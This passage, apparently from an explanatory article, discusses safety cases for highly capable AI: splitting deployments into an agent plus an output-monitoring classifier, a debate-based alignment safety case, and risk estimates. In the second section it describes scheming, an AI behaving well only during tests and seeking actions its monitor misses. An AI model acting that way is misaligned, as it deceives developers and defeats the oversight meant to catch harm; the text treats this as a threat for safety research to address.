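This answers much of the objection, as long as the reviewers are independent and can delay the product's release. It doesn't solve the problem of unknown hazards, because reviewers can record only the doubts that occur to them. The list of doubts may also be empty because nobody looked very hard.

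### Safety cases for highly capable AI

Some AI developers want to use safety cases for general-purpose models. *Safety Cases* (2024) proposes steps much like those for a car. Developers divide the deployment into subsystems, such as an AI agent together with a classifier that monitors its outputs. They first argue that each subsystem is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome on its own, then that interactions between subsystems are unlikely to cause one.

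The premises are harder to support for a highly capable AI than for a pedestrian detector because the AI, unlike the detector, might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Researchers call it scheming when an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. A scheming AI could also look for actions that its monitor misses, so a miss rate measured on accidental errors would no longer apply. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it was not yet obvious how to make a safety case against some threats from AI with sophisticated strategic abilities.

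*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows what such an argument might need. The developers train an AI through debates, a method meant to help people judge answers that they couldn't easily check themselves. The safety case then rests on four claims:

1. The AI has become good at the debate game.
2. Good performance in the game implies that the AI is mostly honest.
3. The AI won't become significantly less honest during deployment.
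4. The setting in which people use the AI can tolerate some errors.

The second claim has the same role as the premise linking a detector's training data to its behaviour on the road. The sketch lists research problems that developers would have to solve before the argument is compelling.

Habli and colleagues object that most work of this kind examines a model's capabilities apart from any particular use. They argue that a model that can explain how to make a biological weapon does no harm by itself, since harm also requires a person with bad intentions and the necessary resources. The safety argument should therefore include the wider system, although this doesn't establish whether the model is scheming.

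*AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases if timelines are short* estimates how much evidence that would take. In an optimistic scenario, which the essay considers about 15% likely, favourable results reduce the probability of scheming to around 3%. To bring the risk of an existential catastrophe down to 0.25%, developers would then need further evidence that is about 13 times as likely if the AI is safe as if it isn't. These figures are one writer's judgements. Even a 0.25% risk is far above the failure rates that engineers accept for a car or an aircraft.
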